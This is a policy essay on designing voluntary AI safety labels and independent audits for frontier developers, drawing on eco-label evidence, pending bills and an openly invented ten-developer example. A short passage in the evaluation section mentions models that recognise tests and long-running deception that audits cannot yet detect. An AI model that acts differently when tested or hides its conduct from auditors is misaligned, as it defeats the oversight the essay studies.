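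An evaluator's leniency would matter more than usual under the draft because the government would have little other evidence. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

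The draft would also override state laws on outside evaluation. Hashim says these include the Illinois law, so the country's first compulsory audits might never begin. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that Anthropic would rewrite this part to make clear that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. If it does, states could add the requirements the draft leaves out.

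### Rating the last two predictions

Prediction 4, that auditors whom developers choose and pay report more compliance than independent ones, is untested in AI. Nobody has published results from both kinds of auditor for the same model under the same rules. The Gujarat experiment is the best reason to expect the prediction to hold. TRUSTe's record also supports it, since its members paid it and it required no changes in response to 3,416 complaints after January 2003. But BBBOnLine also charged its members, up to $7,000 a year, and its sites were no worse than others. Payment by the audited company therefore gives certifiers a reason to be lenient, but some seem not to act on it.

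A direct test needs both the Illinois audit reports, which will be available from 2028, and a second, independent audit. The law does not provide for the second audit, but a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could carry it out.

There is too little evidence to settle whether labels add most where law and public measurement already exist, as prediction 5 claims. The privacy seals give some support to the part about measurement, because the weakness of TRUSTe's seal became clear only when someone other than TRUSTe measured how websites behaved. The part about law looks weaker. TRUSTe's first listed rule, on letting people unsubscribe from emails, repeated a duty that American law already imposed, so the seal could add little there.

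The EU offers only a limited test of the part about law, even though a voluntary code there now has strong public enforcement behind it. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI described how its practices matched the code in July 2026, days before the Commission's powers took effect. The timing suggests that developers take the code more seriously when fines are possible, but a company's account of its own practices doesn't show that it changed any of them. The Act also binds developers that never signed the code, so if they improve as much as the signatories do, the improvement will be due to the law rather than the code.

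## How to design an AI safety label that changes conduct

A label changes conduct when it asks for something that some developers are not yet doing and makes joining worth the cost. The eco-label record suggests seven steps, in this order:

| Step | Choice to make | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Which practices to demand | The first audits pass nearly everyone and ask for no changes |
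| 2. Baseline | What to record, and when | Practices spread between the first consultation and the first measurement |
| 3. Reward | What a developer gains by joining or loses by staying out | Membership grows while the worst developers stay out |
| 4. Auditors | Who chooses and pays them | Repeat tests find errors that mostly favour the developer |
| 5. Rule changes | Who may change a rule, and with how much notice | The number of exceptions rises every year |
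| 6. Suspension | What triggers it and how long it lasts | Developers break a rule, accept the penalty and still come out ahead |
| 7. Evaluation | Which comparison will show an effect | Nobody can name a result that would count against the label |

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a non-profit plans a label for ten frontier developers. Three leaders already do most of what the label might require, five developers are average and two are careless. All the numbers in this example are invented, and amounts of money are per year.

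### 1. Pick requirements that some developers do not yet meet

FSC certification had no detectable effect on deforestation in Mexico, where its promoters started with well-managed forests. In Chile, two of the three schemes slowed a widespread practice. The owner of an AI safety standard should therefore count how many developers already meet each possible requirement.

| Possible requirement | Developers that meet it | Decision |
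|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 10 | Leave out |
| Have an outside team test each major model before release | 4 | Include |
| Make it impossible for one employee to copy the model weights | 4 | Include |
| Test models before using them inside the company | 3 | Include |
| Prove that a model can never cause severe harm | 0 | Leave out, because nobody knows how |

Auditors must also be able to check the requirement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. An auditor can more easily establish whether someone ran a test than how safe the model is.

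According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), some outside assessments add expertise or staff to a developer's own testing and do little to check its safety claims. These would satisfy a label that required only a "third-party assessment", so the label's criteria should explicitly require outsiders to verify the developer's results.

In the invented example, the label's owner finds twelve practices that are each followed by three to six of the ten developers. It sorts them into six pairs of similar difficulty, then tosses a coin to decide which practice in each pair becomes a requirement in year one and which waits until year three. This will make it possible to measure the label's effect in step 7. Any practice too urgent to wait should be left out of the coin toss.

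### 2. Record a baseline before announcing the label

AI developers could start changing their practices as soon as they hear what a label will require, as the Bahamian lobster fishery did. In California, for example, SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set up a system for approving "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess the risks of AI. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 2028 and requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers will see the likely standards well before the state publishes any. Anyone evaluating the scheme should record developers' practices before the groups meet, because the law does not provide for a baseline.

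Blackman and Rivera advise collecting the same data from producers that do not join, which they call harder but critically important. A developer that doesn't plan to join has little reason to help, but the label's owner can still archive its public documents, interview current and former staff in confidence, and keep test results for every model on sale. Public documents alone would measure only what developers disclose, as the White House scores did.

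In the example, the owner spends $3 million on a baseline before consulting anyone. It finds that leading developers follow all twelve practices, average ones follow about a fifth of them, and careless ones follow none.

### 3. Attach a reward or loss large enough for the worst performers

Each member pays an audit fee of $5 million. Meeting the first six requirements costs the leaders nothing, an average developer $20 million and a careless one $150 million. As in the earlier joining model, a developer joins if the label is worth at least the fee plus the cost of changing. The last column is based on the accident risks from the earlier ten-developer example and the assumption that changing halves a developer's risk.

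| Reward | Worth to each developer | Join | Change | Total cost | Chance of a major accident in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | $6m | 3 | 0 | $15m | 9.7% |
| Governments buy only from members | $36m | 8 | 5 | $140m | 9.1% |
| Large cloud platforms also list only members | $360m | 10 | 7 | $450m | 5.3% |

Government contracts bring in the five average developers for an extra $125 million and lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points. Adding the cloud platforms costs another $310 million and lowers it by 3.8 points, about 2.5 times as much per dollar. The careless developers are the most expensive to change, but here changing them also reduces risk the most per dollar. A label owner that judged success by membership would probably stop at eight members.

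CDEI heard something similar from other industries. Market incentives can win over moderately engaged companies, but the least engaged may need rules from above.

Real rewards are also uneven. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence, but it notes that some developers sell little to governments or businesses. One company, Safe Superintelligence, does not prioritise releasing products. Insurers could reward the label with lower premiums, though some are starting to exclude harm from AI from their cover. They are also better placed to price ordinary operating failures than the deeply uncertain risks of developing a frontier model. The cloud platforms in the example have a conflict of interest, since the largest belong to companies that also develop models.

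Legal liability might influence developers that these buyers do not. An early version of SB 813 could have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. This is probably safer, because broad protection in return for a shallow audit would reward developers without changing their conduct. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed the bill, objected that even this clause could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation", but a label designer would want that effect.

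### 4. Separate choosing and paying auditors from the audited firm

The Gujarat experiment is the main evidence for this step. The earlier checklist for independence covers the details. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* lists possible funding sources, such as insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy. It does not recommend one over the others because there is little evidence on which works best.

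Recent American proposals mostly let developers choose their auditors. SB 813 lets approved organizations accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates and regardless of the result. A discussion draft summarised by Rep. Obernolte's office would have required large developers to hire their own licensed verifiers. It would also have made verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, giving them less reason to be strict. Verifiers could still have lost their licences for a material failure of independence.

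The hypothetical label puts each company's $5 million fee into a pool, which pays randomly assigned auditors $4 million per company and keeps $1 million for repeat tests by a second team. If each company releases four major models a year, that leaves $250,000 for repeat tests of each release.

There may be too few auditors for a lottery to work well. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier models. Many of their employers are small and could easily become financially dependent on the developers they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. If there are three qualified firms and ten developers, the lottery will repeatedly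 assign each firm the same clients. The pool should therefore guarantee each firm's income for several years, whatever the firm finds.

### 5. Fix how rules may change and publish every exception

The owner of an AI label should set a fixed procedure for revising its rules rather than ban revisions, because a ban would soon leave the label out of date. In the hypothetical label, the owner revises the rules once a year. The owner can tighten a rule immediately in an emergency, but must give six months' notice and publish its reasons before loosening one. It also scores each version of the rules against a list of requirements that was set at the start and cannot be changed.

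A public register should list every exception with the developer's name, the requirement, the reason and an end date. That would prevent unnamed exceptions like those in ASC's interim standard. The largest developers have the most bargaining power, so a panel that members neither appoint nor fund should decide on exceptions. Any exception should also be open to every member on the same terms.

The reward has to grow as the label adds requirements. In year three the other six practices become compulsory, at about the same cost as the first six, which brings an average developer's total to $45 million. If government contracts, worth $36 million, are the only reward, all five average developers would leave or press for a delay. If the cloud platforms also take part, even the careless developers would stay, since they would pay $305 million for a label worth $360 million.

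### 6. Suspend quickly and visibly

MSC's deadlines of up to five years would be far too slow for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an audit's findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. The invented label applies this to its certificates, so if a member releases a major model without the required outside test, its certificate is suspended the same day, with no committee vote needed.

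Speed is not enough, though, if a developer gains more by breaking the rule than it loses. Suppose a developer can earn $60 million by skipping the test and releasing a model six weeks early. If only government contracts depend on the label, suspension costs $3 million a month and would have to last 20 months to cancel the gain. If access to the cloud platforms also depends on it, suspension costs $30 million a month and two months would be enough. Gujarat's worst polluters likewise cut their pollution where a damaging report was likely to get their power disconnected.

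Nobody has good evidence on how fast a suspension needs to be. A mistaken suspension could do serious damage, so the developer should get a ruling on any appeal within days. Suspension should stop new contracts but let hospitals and government offices keep using the systems they already have. The fisheries on four overfished stocks left MSC while suspended. If a developer does the same, the public register should record it so that the developer cannot present its exit as an ordinary business decision.

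### 7. Plan the evaluation

With only ten developers, the evaluators can compare practices instead of companies, using the coin tosses from step 1. An independent team checks which practices the five average developers follow at baseline and again after two years. Five developers and six practices give 30 combinations to check in each group.

| Practices | Followed at the baseline | Followed after two years |
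|---|---|---|
| Six required from year one | 6 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Six not required until year three | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

The required practices rose from 20% to 90% and the delayed ones from 20% to 40%. The estimated effect is therefore 70 − 20 = 50 percentage points. Both figures come from the same developers, so their choice to join does not matter for this comparison.

One energetic manager could introduce several practices at once, so these 60 combinations are not 60 separate pieces of evidence. A fairer test uses the coin tosses. Six tosses can fall in 64 ways, and the evaluators can recalculate the gap for each. If the label had no effect, each practice would have spread just as far whichever way its coin fell, so the actual tosses would have a 1 in 64 chance (about 1.6%) of giving the largest gap.

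The estimate will still be too high if developers move staff from the delayed practices to the required ones, or too low if they adopt the delayed practices early because they know they will be required later.

**Staggered entry** can provide a second comparison. A shortage of auditors would probably force some members to wait anyway, so the scheme draws lots to decide which five of the ten have their first audit now and which five wait a year. Like the random delay that Blackman and Rivera proposed for eco-labels, this comparison would miss changes that members make while preparing for an audit. Blackman and Rivera also suggest giving certificates above a cut-off score and comparing producers just above it with those just below, but with only ten developers, hardly any would score close to the cut-off.

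Studying model releases instead of members gives a larger sample. Eight members with four major releases a year produce 64 releases in two years. If the pool paid auditors a bonus for accuracy on a randomly chosen half of these, and auditors normally passed half of all releases, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the bonus's effect only if the bonus changed the pass rate by about 35 percentage points. In Gujarat, the whole package of new rules changed the same firms' reports by 18 points, and this study would probably miss an effect of that size. If it found no difference, the bonus might be useless, or auditors might already be honest.

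**Repeated independent tests** of the same model are more informative. Suppose a second team retests all 64 releases with the same access and disagrees with the first auditor on 16. In 14, the auditor passed a model that the second team would have failed, and in two the reverse happened. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so it would be strong evidence that auditors lean towards developers. Evaluators should also keep the baseline models so that they can run new tests on them and tell whether models have improved or the tests have become easier.

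Before they see any results, the evaluators should publish all these comparisons and say which outcomes would count as failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the same for audits.

Even a well-run study of this kind could not show whether the label prevents disasters. If the yearly risk fell from 9.7% to 5.3%, the chance of five years without an accident would rise only from 60% to 76%. The study would also reveal little about the two careless developers, because a new chief executive at one of them could change its conduct as much as any label. It would miss a change in a company's attitude to safety that improved all twelve practices equally, and models that recognise tests could distort its results. It could also miss deliberate concealment. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit, and only the top two aim to detect long-running deception. The paper concluded in January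 2026 that neither was technically feasible yet.

### Four trade-offs

An AI safety label needs careless developers to join, so it should probably have a few strictly enforced requirements rather than many leniently enforced ones. If two of the six requirements account for most of the risk reduction and cost a careless developer $60 million, a label with only those two would need a reward of $65 million instead of $155 million.

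**One pass mark or graded levels.** An earlier version of SB 813 would have created minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Grades give weak developers a level they can reach, but they can also lead better developers to settle for a lower one. Suppose the example's label is worth $36 million and the owner adds an entry grade worth $32 million. The entry grade requires changes that cost a careless developer $25 million and an average one $3 million. Both careless developers join, each gaining $2 million after the fee. But an average developer gains $24 million from the entry grade and only $11 million from the full label, so all five average developers switch to the entry grade. To keep them, the full label would have to be worth at least $49 million.

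The levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* grade how confident the auditor is, not how safe the developer is. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks, covers one system, and relies heavily on what the company says. A label should state the auditor's confidence and the developer's safety separately, or buyers may mistake a confident audit for a good result.

**Certifying a company or a model.** A certificate for one model is easy to understand but soon goes out of date. CDEI found that the more detailed a certificate is, the shorter its useful life may be. A model certificate also misses models that a company uses only internally, and a company could submit its safest model. A company certificate covers security and decision-making, but as with ISO/IEC 42001, the holder could still release a dangerous model. The best compromise is probably to certify the company only if every major model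 passes its own tests, as the invented label does.

Thieves could use a full audit report to find where model weights are badly protected, but publishing only a pass or fail would make it hard to detect a lenient auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a public summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The non-profit METR has already reviewed an unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The labelling body can publish dates, pass rates, exceptions and suspensions without describing how to attack anything.

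### When to prefer law to a label

Law is the better choice when the worst developers would refuse any reward the label's supporters can offer. In the example, a careless developer joins only for $155 million or more, whereas a law can bind it without payment. The case for law is stronger when one company's mistake could harm people who never bought its product, and when auditors already know how to check the requirement. A label suits practices that are still changing or would be hard to write into law.

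Blackman and Rivera describe a dolphin-safe standard that became compulsory in 1990 for American ships catching tuna in the eastern tropical Pacific. Hicks and colleagues (2008) found that these ships switched to methods that killed fewer dolphins. Their study compared 1990–92 with 1980–81 and did not adjust for other changes in the fleet, so it is only modest evidence that compulsion and close monitoring caused the switch.

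A law needs the same design work as a label. According to BillTrack50's summary, the federal FRONTIER Act would require annual audits of large developers and ongoing assessment of the very largest by licensed verifiers. The thresholds for the very largest would be $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Under the bill text published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the verifiers would judge whether these developers' safety frameworks are adequate. This goes further than the Illinois audits, which test only compliance. The bill went to two House committees in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since.

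A voluntary scheme can prepare for such a law by training auditors and showing which requirements they can check and how much compliance costs. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that demanding more audits than the profession can deliver encourages auditors to cut corners. Several states are moving gradually toward AI audits. Besides SB 813, California has created a register that anyone who offers AI audits must join, and Virginia is studying how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Fathom, which promotes this model, reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in 2026.

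The main objection to voluntary schemes is that they delay regulation. Companies can point to them as proof that a law is unnecessary, and legislators can claim to have acted. California's SB 813 gives this argument some support. Amendments in August 2026 removed a planned state commission and the instruction to write safety standards, and left a procedure for approving auditors that no developer has to use. This procedure might be a first step, or the state might do nothing more for years.

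The record does not show whether voluntary schemes speed up or delay binding law. Chile's native forest law had stalled before the labels arrived and passed a few years afterwards. Nobody can tell whether the White House commitments brought the American state laws forward or held them back. The industry is divided. The Business Software Alliance opposed even a voluntary scheme, partly because it feared the scheme would become compulsory in practice. OpenAI, one of its members, has endorsed compulsory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

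A label's owner can reduce the risk of delay by setting a date to review it. The owner in the invented example could promise that if either careless developer is still outside the label after two years, it will say so publicly and offer legislators its requirements, audit results and cost figures as the basis for a law. Someone else should decide whether that condition has been met, because an owner funded by members' fees would lose its income if a law replaced the label.
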